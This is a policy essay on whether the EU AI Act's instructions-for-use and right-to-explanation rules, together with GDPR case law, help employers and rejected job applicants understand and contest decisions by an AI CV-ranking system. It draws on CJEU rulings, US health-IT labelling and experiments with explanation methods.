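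Most states are giving supervision of systems like the ranker to existing institutions. Italy's contact point is its cybersecurity agency, Latvia's its consumer rights centre and Lithuania's its telecommunications regulator. Each has some of the expertise that Article 70 requires of an authority's staff, who must between them understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Spain is an exception, with a specialised AI agency that would supervise hiring tools under a draft law.

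#### Staff and expertise

In 2021 the Commission estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 full-time staff to enforce the Act, or between 27 and 675 across the EU. Busuioc and colleagues report criticism that the estimate was too optimistic, and Söderlund points to the underfunded authorities that enforce the GDPR as a worrying precedent. If a thorough check of one system took an inspector six weeks, an authority with ten inspectors could check about 75 systems a year, across hiring, credit, education and all its other fields.

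Even well-funded authorities may struggle to find these people. Söderlund cites Eurostat figures showing that over 60% of companies had difficulty filling vacancies for computing specialists, and public authorities recruit from the same pool. CMS, a firm that advises companies, doubts that most authorities could interpret an AI system's source code and considers demands for it disproportionate in almost all cases. The firm has an interest in that view, but its doubt about expertise is reasonable. National authorities can consult experts from the Act's scientific panel, but the panel has at most 60 members, who also serve the AI Office, and states may have to pay for their advice.

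The AI Office has a similar problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff in July 2026. The amendments gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and promised it "adequate resources", but left the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. The Office can recover the costs of an investigation only if the company broke the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

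Uneven staffing could also produce uneven protection. Söderlund warns that a government might keep its authority weak to attract AI companies. Under Article 81 of the Act, if one authority restricts the CV ranker and another objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. But this procedure only covers measures an authority has taken, so it offers no remedy when an authority does nothing.

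#### What inspectors find when they look

Hiring tools have no enforcement record under the high-risk rules yet, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of supervision. Authorities can find many faulty products when the check is simple. In 2024 they circulated 4,137 alerts through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous consumer goods. Cosmetics were the largest group, and 97% of those contained BMHCA, a banned fragrance that inspectors could often spot in the list of ingredients. Inspectors could not tell from a CV ranker's label that it misses too many suitable women.

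Audits of government algorithms are a closer comparison. Busuioc and colleagues cite two reports by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks public spending. In 2021 the court found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred questions about quality to the supplier. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms itself, and six failed basic requirements. The problems included inadequate checks on performance and bias, and weak protection against unauthorised access. Nine algorithms are too few to show how common such faults are, but a competent auditor found them without waiting for suppliers to report them.

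## Do instructions for use help the organisations that deploy the system?

Article 13 of the AI Act is meant to let deployers answer questions about an algorithm themselves, instead of referring them to its supplier as the Dutch ministries did. It requires the software firm to inform the logistics company about the CV ranker. Because the article has been postponed, nobody can yet study instructions written under it, and the best evidence on whether they will help comes from medicine.

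### What the firm must tell the employer

Besides designing the ranker to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output, the firm must supply instructions for use, which have to be concise, complete, correct and clear. Their main contents could look like this for the CV ranker:

| Article 13(3) | What the firm might write | What the employer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | "Ranks applications for warehouse and logistics jobs" | Avoid using it for accountants |
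| Accuracy and the metrics used | "Missed 15% of suitable applicants in a test on 2,000 applications" | Compare products, or decide how far down the list to read |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that create risks | "Scores are unreliable for translated CVs" | Have a recruiter read those CVs |
| Technical characteristics relevant to explaining the output, where applicable | "The score measures similarity to applicants whom employers hired in the past" | Watch for old preferences |
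| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | "Missed 18% of suitable women and 12% of suitable men" | Read further down the list, or buy another ranker |
| Input, training and test data, when appropriate | "Twelve employers supplied the training data" | Judge whether its own applicants are similar |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | "Differences of under five points mean little" | Treat 68 and 70 as a tie |
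| Changes planned in advance | "We retrain the model every quarter" | Expect scores to shift |
| Human oversight measures | "Read 40 randomly chosen applications from below the cut-off" | Plan the recruiters' time |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant | "Export the log every month" | Keep records for a dispute |

Much of the information in the instructions for use also appears in the technical documentation. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2025) sees good reasons for giving deployers only a selection of that documentation. A short document is easier to understand and can protect trade secrets. But the provider makes the selection, and the Act does not specify how much detail the instructions must include.

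The words "when appropriate" in Article 13 could matter a great deal to women who apply. Annex IV requires the technical file to state accuracy for specific groups, but under Article 13 the firm could argue that the employer needs only the overall 15%. An authority would probably reject that argument for a hiring tool, where discrimination is one of the main risks. However, the employer might never raise the omission, because it can't see what the firm left out.

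According to Recital 72, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the instructions should also help deployers choose the right system and inform them which uses the provider rules out. An employer that first reads the instructions after signing a three-year contract can still learn which uses are ruled out, but it has already chosen the system.

### What employers must do with the instructions

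Under Article 26(1), the logistics company must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the ranker according to the instructions. The supplier's instructions therefore legally bind its customer, which risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring them.

This makes the wording important. If the instructions tell employers to read 40 randomly chosen applications from below the cut-off, a company that reads only the top 20 breaks the law. At three minutes each, the extra reading takes two hours per vacancy and gives the applicant ranked 230th roughly a one-in-ten chance (40 in 380) that a person will look at her CV. If the instructions only advise "appropriate caution", nobody can tell whether the company followed them. The firm selling the ranker might also be tempted to add warnings such as "verify every score independently", which no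 customer could follow without giving up the ranker. Such a warning would protect the firm in a later dispute more than it would protect applicants.

Human oversight also depends on the instructions. Article 14 covers both the controls that the firm builds into the product and the steps it leaves to the employer. Together, these must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter with the authority to move a translated CV up the list may still see no reason to do so if nobody has told them that the ranker misreads such CVs.

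#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess in advance how a system could affect people's rights. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The logistics company is therefore exempt, but a city council using the same ranker to hire a warehouse planner would have to do the assessment.

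Before first using the ranker, the council would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the ranker, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information supplied under Article 13
- how it will carry out human oversight, following the instructions for use
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

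It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

Suppose 50 suitable women and 50 suitable men apply to the council over a year. If its applicants and cut-off resemble those in the firm's test, the council should expect the ranker to miss about nine of the women and six of the men. If the instructions gave only the overall figure of 15%, the council would expect it to miss seven or eight of each, and even an honest assessment would not find the greater risk to women.

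The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, as ranking job applicants often will. This duty can also cover the logistics company, and Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the Article 13 information in that assessment. Article 27 lets the council build on its data protection assessment, so the fundamental rights assessment only has to add what the earlier one left out. The 2026 amendments added cross-references to the data protection assessment.

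### Does Article 13 require explanations?

The recruiter sees that the applicant scored 41. Whether the software firm must also show why depends on what "interpret" means in Article 13.

Schnurr distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of interpreting a system's output. In the broad sense, people can interpret the output if they understand how the system generally works and how far they can rely on its results. In the narrow sense, they must understand why it produced this particular output, for instance which details of the CV would have to change for the score to rise. A statement such as "Differences of under five points mean little" helps people interpret scores in the broad sense. Interpreting them in the narrow sense requires a model that people can read, like the three-term formula, or a post-hoc explanation of each score.

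In Schnurr's view, information about the system's characteristics, abilities and limits is generally enough, and a provider needs to explain individual outputs only if it can't control a particular risk in any other way. Schnurr draws support from Panigutti and colleagues, who concluded in a 2023 paper that the Commission's 2021 draft did not require explainable-AI methods and relied mainly on documentation, transparency about the system and human oversight. In 2021, however, Francesco Sovrano and colleagues had taken the same draft to impose explainability obligations and discussed how to measure whether a system met them.

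The Act's wording gives some support to both sides. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to cover technical measures that help deployers interpret the output, and Article 14(4)(c) mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available". The final Act also added two items to the draft's list of contents: the characteristics relevant to explaining the output and the information needed to interpret it. Panigutti and colleagues analysed a text without these additions, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the final Act. However, both additions apply only "where applicable". Legislators also weakened Article 14(4)(c). The draft required overseers to take interpretation tools into account "in particular", but the final version mentions them only as an example.

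Schnurr's reading fits the final text better, because it would be odd to base a duty to explain every output on phrases like "where applicable". Under this reading, the firm must still enable recruiters to interpret the scores. It could test this by showing them pairs of applications and asking which differences in score they would act on. If many recruiters treated 70 as clearly better than 68, the sentence about five points would not be working.

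#### The price of an interpretable model

The legal dispute stems from a disagreement about whether interpretable models must be less accurate. Schnurr argues that black-box models are accurate because they capture complex patterns, so a model simple enough for people to follow must lose some accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom the paper cites, rejects this trade-off and wants developers to use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

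Schnurr's claim seems too general. If the real pattern is simple, or the data are too noisy to reveal a complicated one, a complex model gains little accuracy over a simple one. Schnurr accepts that specialised interpretable models can be fairly accurate on tabular data, though much less so on text or video. A system that ranks applicants using fixed fields for years of experience and diplomas might therefore lose little accuracy by using a formula, while one that uses whole CVs could lose more.

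Interpretable models are not always easier for people to understand. Schnurr cites a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues that measured how well people could anticipate a model's output and found that some interpretable models did worse than black boxes. Post-hoc explanations avoid the loss of accuracy that can come with interpretable models, but they can misrepresent what the model did.

Because of these problems, Schnurr suggests that providers consider telling deployers how uncertain an output is. If the firm finds that rewording a CV without changing any facts typically moves its score by up to six points, the screen could show 41 as "35 to 47". With a cut-off of 70, a recruiter would know that an applicant with 66 might have passed with different phrasing, and that the applicant with 41 would not. However, the range would not reveal bias. If the ranker penalises her career gap in every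 version of her CV, her score will be unfair even though it stays stable when the wording changes.

### What would make the instructions more useful?

Schnurr's practical proposals start from the model card, which covers much of what Article 13 requires. A "system card" would also cover the parts of the product around the model, such as the CV ranker's prompt and cut-off. The firm would also have to say more about the risks.

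Each new version would come with a list of changes, as software updates often do, but the list would also cover changes in risks and limits. If version 3.3 handled translated CVs better but missed more applicants with foreign diplomas, the employer would learn both. Employers would report problems to the firm, which would add them to the instructions for all its customers. One employer might notice in March that the ranker loses the second page of some scanned CVs, and the others could start checking their scans in April. Employers would report much more than serious incidents, and the firm would not have to predict every problem before the sale.

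Schnurr also wants guidance for each field, with agreed metrics, test procedures and possibly shared test data. If two firms measure their miss rates on different applications, both can report 15% even though one firm's ranker is much better. Shared tests would make the figures comparable, as long as someone regularly changed the data so that firms could not tune their products to it.

#### A benchmark for accuracy

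An employer told that a ranker misses 15% of suitable applicants still needs a benchmark to judge whether that rate is good. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. Schnurr proposes that a system should at least match the average accuracy of people doing the same task. If organisations commonly use a conventional technical system that does better than people, its accuracy would be the minimum. The comparison would also include other AI systems that have been the state of the art for a reasonable time, but not an exceptional new system that no others can match.

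A provider that met the benchmark would be presumed compliant. One that missed it could still sell its product if it proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks of lower accuracy.

An average miss rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose that recruiters working alone miss 16% of suitable women and 16% of suitable men. With an overall miss rate of 15%, the CV ranker would meet the benchmark, even though it misses 18% of suitable women. Applying the benchmark to each group separately would reveal this difference.

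Accuracy is harder to measure in hiring, which Schnurr uses as an example, because people can reasonably disagree about who was the right candidate, whereas a scan either shows a tumour or it doesn't. For tasks without an accepted measure of accuracy, Schnurr proposes that a system be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users or a subgroup of them, judged case by case. For the CV ranker, this test would have to cover applicants, who do not use the system. The software firm would also decide whether its own system passes, because makers of hiring tools assess their own products.

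Several large technology companies, including Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported the project. The benchmark would give providers more legal certainty. It would also replace an undefined adjective with a comparison that an authority could check, at least in fields where people agree on the right answer.

### The American label for hospital software

The United States has tried a duty much like Article 13 in health care, and is about to abolish it. Electronic health record software often includes predictive tools, such as those that warn of sepsis or estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These cover who built and funded the tool, its purpose and intended population, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance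 plans (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers must also apply risk management to these tools.

The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. They resemble the contents of Article 13, except that Article 13 does not require disclosure of who paid for the system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) is the federal office in charge of certification. Under the guidance in its *Decision support interventions*, the duty applies to any tool, including one made by another company, that a developer has explicitly offered customers the ability to use as part of its certified product. Certification is voluntary, but The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals rely on certified records.

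In December 2025, less than a year after the duty took effect, ONC proposed to remove it. The office adopted this change on 26 October 2026, and both the source attributes and the risk management duty will end on 28 December. ONC dropped many of its other planned cuts. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists 34 of 60 certification criteria for removal, but the final rule removed only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

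#### Who was supposed to read it?

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's main reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects the whole deregulation package to save $1.55 billion, of which the cards are only one part.

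A large majority of those who commented on the proposal opposed removing the label. Some said its real readers were the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and monitor its safety. This is a strong objection, because these staff and doctors need the information at different times. A doctor on a night shift has little use for a description of the training data, but a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts may reject one because its maker never tested it on children. That decision protects patients even if no doctor reads the label. Likewise, a recruiter at the logistics company need not read the ranker's instructions if the person who buys it does and sets the cut-off accordingly.

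However, the objection is also about what the label could do. Neither the number of times clinicians open a card nor the number of comments in its favour can show whether it was useful to hospital committees. Finding out would require comparing the tools that hospitals bought, restricted or switched off with and without the label. The duty will have lasted just under two years, which leaves little time for such a study.

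ONC's third reason is incomplete because many of the tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out. For those tools, the discrimination rule is the only remaining federal safeguard. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to demand them in its contract. A large hospital group may succeed, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Under Article 13, the logistics company would get its information without negotiating.

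### Does the information change decisions?

Staff who do see information about a system may not make better decisions. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. For some cases they also saw a prediction from either an ordinary AI model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance by linking pneumonia to old age. A randomly chosen group also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

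| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased models did far more harm than the ordinary model did good. The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and that difference could be due to chance. The clinicians should have been able to tell from the highlighted images that something was wrong, but most apparently did not. A recruiter who sees "career gap" beside a low score could miss the problem in the same way.

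The clinicians in the experiment worked on written cases, not real patients. Article 13 calls for plain statements, such as "this model overdiagnoses pneumonia in elderly patients", which do not require a busy reader to work out the fault from an image. Such statements may work better than explanations, but the researchers did not test them.

An explanation of one person's result can also affect decisions about other people. Schnurr cites a 2023 study by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, who found that people changed how they judged later cases after seeing explanations for earlier ones. People were also more likely to follow an explanation that confirmed what they already believed. If a recruiter who distrusts career gaps reads in the ranker's explanation that a gap lowered one applicant's score, the recruiter may start marking down other applicants for the same reason, including those the ranker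 rated highly.

Good performance figures can make users less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs with the help of AI of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, spent less time on each CV and more often simply accepted the recommendation. The experiment varied the quality of the AI and not the wording of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about Article 13. Still, it suggests that employers should have recruiters keep reading CVs even when the miss rate is low, and that the instructions should state the miss rate together with the checks that recruiters still have to make.

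People do overrule AI when their job is to review its decisions. WISeR, a pilot programme of the US health insurance scheme Medicare, uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the programme through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38).

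These figures do not show that the reviewers were always right. But the companies that supply the AI are paid partly from the savings on denied requests, so they have a reason to make it too strict, and the review at least reduced the effect. The reviewers could do this because they saw the requests that the AI had not approved. A recruiter who reads only the ranker's top 20 applications cannot catch any mistakes the ranker made about the other 380. An instruction to read 40 of those would help the applicant ranked 230th more than a better explanation of the 20 on the screen.

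## What are affected people told, and can they use it to contest a decision?

Suppose the recruiter's 40 random picks do not include the applicant ranked 230th, and the logistics company rejects her in October 2028. She never sees the instructions for use. The AI Act gives her the right to receive a notice, get an explanation if she asks for one, and complain to an authority. Her rights under the GDPR are older and stronger but cover fewer decisions.

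### Notice that AI is involved

Article 26(11), reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, requires the company to tell people if a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. It doesn't specify when the company must tell them or what else the notice must contain. Under Recital 93 of the Act, the notice should give the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding.

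Workers get slightly more, because Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian telecoms regulator, applies this duty to software that filters job applications. An outside applicant is not yet a worker but may benefit indirectly, because a works council can ask how the software treats career gaps before the company first uses it to fill a vacancy. Article 2(11) of the Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets member states and collective agreements give workers more protection.

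### Explanation on request

Article 86, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the employer if:

- the employer took the decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way
- she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights

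She meets all three conditions, the last of which depends on her own view of the harm. The employer must therefore give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline. It does not apply where EU or national law makes exceptions, or where EU law already provides the same right.

Here is what the company might send her at each stage, with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result, as the most detailed version:

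| Message | What she can do with it | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: "We use an AI system to help assess applications." | Ask for an explanation | Whether the system ranked her, and whether anyone read her CV |
| Explanation: "Our system scored your application 41 out of 100 and ranked it 230th of 400. No recruiter read it. The main elements were your career gap and your limited experience with warehouse software." | Ask a recruiter to read the CV; point out that her software experience was on the second page, which the scanner lost | How much each element counted |
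| Counterfactual: "Without the career gap, your application would have scored 72 and ranked 18th." | Argue that the gap alone kept her out of the top 20, and that such a rule disadvantages women | Whether the figures are true, and which other changes would have had the same effect |

The counterfactual about her career gap gives the applicant grounds to challenge the decision, because the gap arguably should not have counted. It doesn't help with her next application, since she can't undo the gap. "With three more years' experience you would have ranked 19th" would give her a goal but no grounds for a challenge. Both statements could be true, and a company that expects a lawsuit would rather send the one about experience.

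Article 86 may not require a counterfactual, since "main elements" could mean just the two factors in the explanation. In its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, insists that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Recital 171 supports this reading because it calls for an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights. But the article itself doesn't mention challenging a decision, and it gives the applicant no right to have hers reconsidered.

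AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published a commentary predicting that Article 86 would have limited practical effect alongside the equivalent GDPR right. I think this underestimates its effect on hiring. The GDPR right depends on a decision "based solely on automated processing", while Article 86 also covers decisions by a recruiter who reads every CV and gives the AI system's ranking some weight.

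### Complaint

The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but that authority can't give her the job or award her damages. If she complains to a data protection authority and it wrongly finds no problem, she can ask a court to reconsider the substance of her complaint, a right with no equivalent in the AI Act. The CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, confirmed in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that courts can fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint.

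### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

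A company can try to avoid having to explain a decision by splitting the work with another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay loans and passed the figure to banks. It argued that only the bank made a decision. A customer could then have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the figure.

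The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the CJEU relied on that finding when it applied Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site. A score that a lender gives little weight might not count as a decision.

In the CV-ranking case, the applicant's grounds for contesting her rejection depend largely on what recruiters do with the list. Nobody opened her CV, so she can argue that the company rejected her solely by automated means, whatever it did with the top 20. If recruiters shortlisted two of the 380 applicants below the cut-off, the other 378, or 99.5%, would still get the result their rank implied, which looks like the German finding. If recruiters read all 400 CVs and often departed from the ranking, she would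 probably have to rely on Article 86.

If Article 22 does apply, she may not need an explanation to win. The Court described the article as a prohibition in principle, which holds whether or not anyone invokes it. The company would have to show that one of the exceptions fits, and it would struggle to show that a job applicant freely consented. "No recruiter read it" is therefore the most useful sentence in the explanation above, because it helps her show that Article 22 applies. A company with good legal advice will be tempted to leave that point vague for the same reason.

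If a software firm only processes CVs on an employer's instructions, the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection. The employer must then give the rejected applicant the explanation and get the material for it from the firm.

### What "meaningful information" means

The case that settled most about the content of an explanation began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her credit as too poor. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

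An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the woman who was scored would need: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and what it produced. The company must describe the procedure and principles it *actually* applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court derived these requirements from the purpose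 of the right, which is to let people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it effectively.

So the software firm could not satisfy the GDPR by publishing the ranker's weights. Publishing a three-term formula might be enough if the company added the applicant's own values and explained the result, since she could follow that. The Court also suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is a counterfactual like the one in the table. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

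The Court did not adopt the expert's list. CK wanted enough information, including other people's scores, to verify the explanation herself. She can check her own data under the general right of access, and the company must explain why its "actual" result differed from the one it had sent her. An authority or a judge may have to check anything beyond that.

#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to explain more because doing so would affect a trade secret, and Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise such a secret. The Court held that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and may order full or partial disclosure. This is again qualified transparency, but here the applicant herself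 can start the process.

Contesting a decision can be slow. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the CJEU answered in February 2025. An employer would have filled the warehouse job long before then, so an applicant facing the same delay could mostly hope for compensation and a better procedure for others.

#### Later cases

A Bulgarian case has already tested the wording of Article 86. The telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over a contract, and the Sofia District Court asked the EU Court of Justice how much the customer is entitled to know about the automated calculation (case C-806/24; Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025),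 it also asked whether a consumer may have to pay part of the legal costs if the company explains its automated decision clearly only once the case is in court. An applicant who has to sue before learning the reasons for a decision faces the same risk of legal costs.

In its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2025), the CJEU found a second request in the same dispute manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information, so the order gives no guidance on explanations. EU Law Radar, a site that follows pending cases, lists a question in C-245/25 on whether a company satisfies Article 86 if an expert has checked the AI's result. I hope not, since an assurance that the ranking is correct gives the applicant no reasoning to challenge. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) describes an Austrian case, C-568/25,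 about when the right applies, specifically whether an online shop makes an automated decision when it refuses payment by instalments because of a credit rating.

The right of access could also become narrower. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that a patient could demand a free first copy of their medical records even to prepare a claim against a dentist. A pending amendment to the GDPR would let companies refuse a request or charge a fee if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. An applicant collecting evidence of discrimination could be among the first accused of such abuse. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler*, a law firm's commentary on a later CJEU ruling about abusive requests, notes that the proposal sets a lower burden of proof than the Court's approach. The EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to reconsider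 the proposal. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act took effect.

### Can anyone explain one score?

The law now requires a company to give the reasons it "actually applied". For a neural network, the company has to get these reasons from a post-hoc method, and several are in common use. LIME scores many slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP replaces the applicant's details with those of other people, records how the score changes, and divides the difference among the details. Counterfactual methods search for a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision.

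Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanation methods can't achieve the law's aims. They don't object to a developer using SHAP to debug a model, because everyone involved wants the same thing. But a rejected applicant and the company that rejected her have different interests. The company chooses the explanation method, and it may expect her to use the explanation against it.

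The choice of explanation method matters because the methods disagree. Bordt and colleagues applied four of them to one person's result from a model that predicts income. SHAP singled out the first of 12 features, while DiCE gave most weight to the ninth. On a data set of German credit applicants with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. An examiner can rule out a method that ignores the model altogether, but has no further fact to establish which of the remaining answers is the true reason. Bordt and colleagues argue that no single true reason exists in a complicated model.

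#### A disagreement in three terms

The problem does not need a neural network. Suppose the firm uses its old formula (two points per year of experience, ten for a diploma, minus five for a career gap), and the applicant has five years' experience, a diploma and a gap. To find the main reason for her low score, the company compares her points with an average:

| | Experience | Diploma | Career gap | Total |
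|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 11 | 6 | −1 | 16 |
| Average of applicants near the cut-off | 18 | 9 | −1 | 26 |

She loses four points on the gap whether she is compared with all applicants or only with those near the cut-off. But she loses one point on experience in the first comparison and eight in the second, so the main reason changes from the gap to experience. In its common form, SHAP gives exactly these differences for such a formula, and its user chooses the comparison group.

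Whoever gives a counterfactual explanation has a similar choice about what to disclose. With a cut-off of 26 points, she would have passed with six more years' experience (27 points), or with three more years and no gap (26 points). Both are true, but only the second shows that the gap counted against her.

Bordt and colleagues show that explanations also depend on the choice of model. Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions in a diabetes data set still produced different SHAP explanations for the same person. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for another. A firm could therefore choose, from several equally accurate ranking models, the one whose explanations looked most innocent, and an outsider would find it hard to object.

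They advise examiners to ignore the explanations. Checking whether an explanation fits the model requires sending inputs to the model, and anyone who can do that can test directly for discrimination. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave a company this much discretion has to forbid black-box models for the decision in question and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. The formula above suggests that people could argue over the "main" reason even then, but the applicant could see all three terms and decide for herself.

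#### Replies

Later theoretical work further supports their view. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that popular methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves. They found that running the model repeatedly can work better once the question is clearly defined. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Chung, Chung and colleagues see no method with a clear advantage and fear that duties to explain will become a box-ticking exercise.

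Still, the case against post-hoc explanations is weaker for counterfactuals than for lists of important factors. An authority can test the claim "Without the gap you would have scored 72" by deleting the gap, running version 3.2 again and reading the score, provided that the log identifies the version and the input. It can't disprove "Your gap was the main reason", because that depends on the comparison used. Rerunning the system can expose false counterfactuals, but not true ones that were chosen selectively.

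Letting the applicant choose the question would prevent this selection. If she suspects that the 14-month gap in her CV lowered her score, she could ask for her score without it, and the company would not choose which change to report. The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data leaves room for this, although neither the GDPR nor Article 86 expressly gives her the choice. The number of questions would need a limit, since enough answers would reveal a simple scoring formula and help people tailor their CVs. Some questions also have no single answer. To remove the gap, for example, the company has to fill those 14 months with something else, and the score may depend on what it puts there.

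Bordt and colleagues also treat the developer and the organisation using the system as one party, on the grounds that their interests usually align. Those interests may conflict in hiring, where an employer facing a discrimination claim has good reason to show that the software caused the problem and may want an explanation that the developer would rather not supply.

### What laypeople make of explanations

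An explanation has to help the person who reads it as well as be honest. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) recommends testing explanations on their intended readers, using measures such as satisfaction, trust and understanding. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its supporters for the project included Uber and the British regulator Ofcom. Readers can be satisfied with an explanation, or trust it, without understanding it, so explanations for people deciding whether to contest a rejection should be tested for understanding.

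Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) used a simulated online life insurance adviser to test explanations based on the client's characteristics, which French law requires sellers to give. Compared with no explanation, these did not improve non-experts' understanding or help them judge when to follow the advice. A conversational version made people trust the adviser more, whether or not they understood it. These results are a problem for Article 86, because listing personal characteristics is the easiest way to present the "main elements" of a decision.

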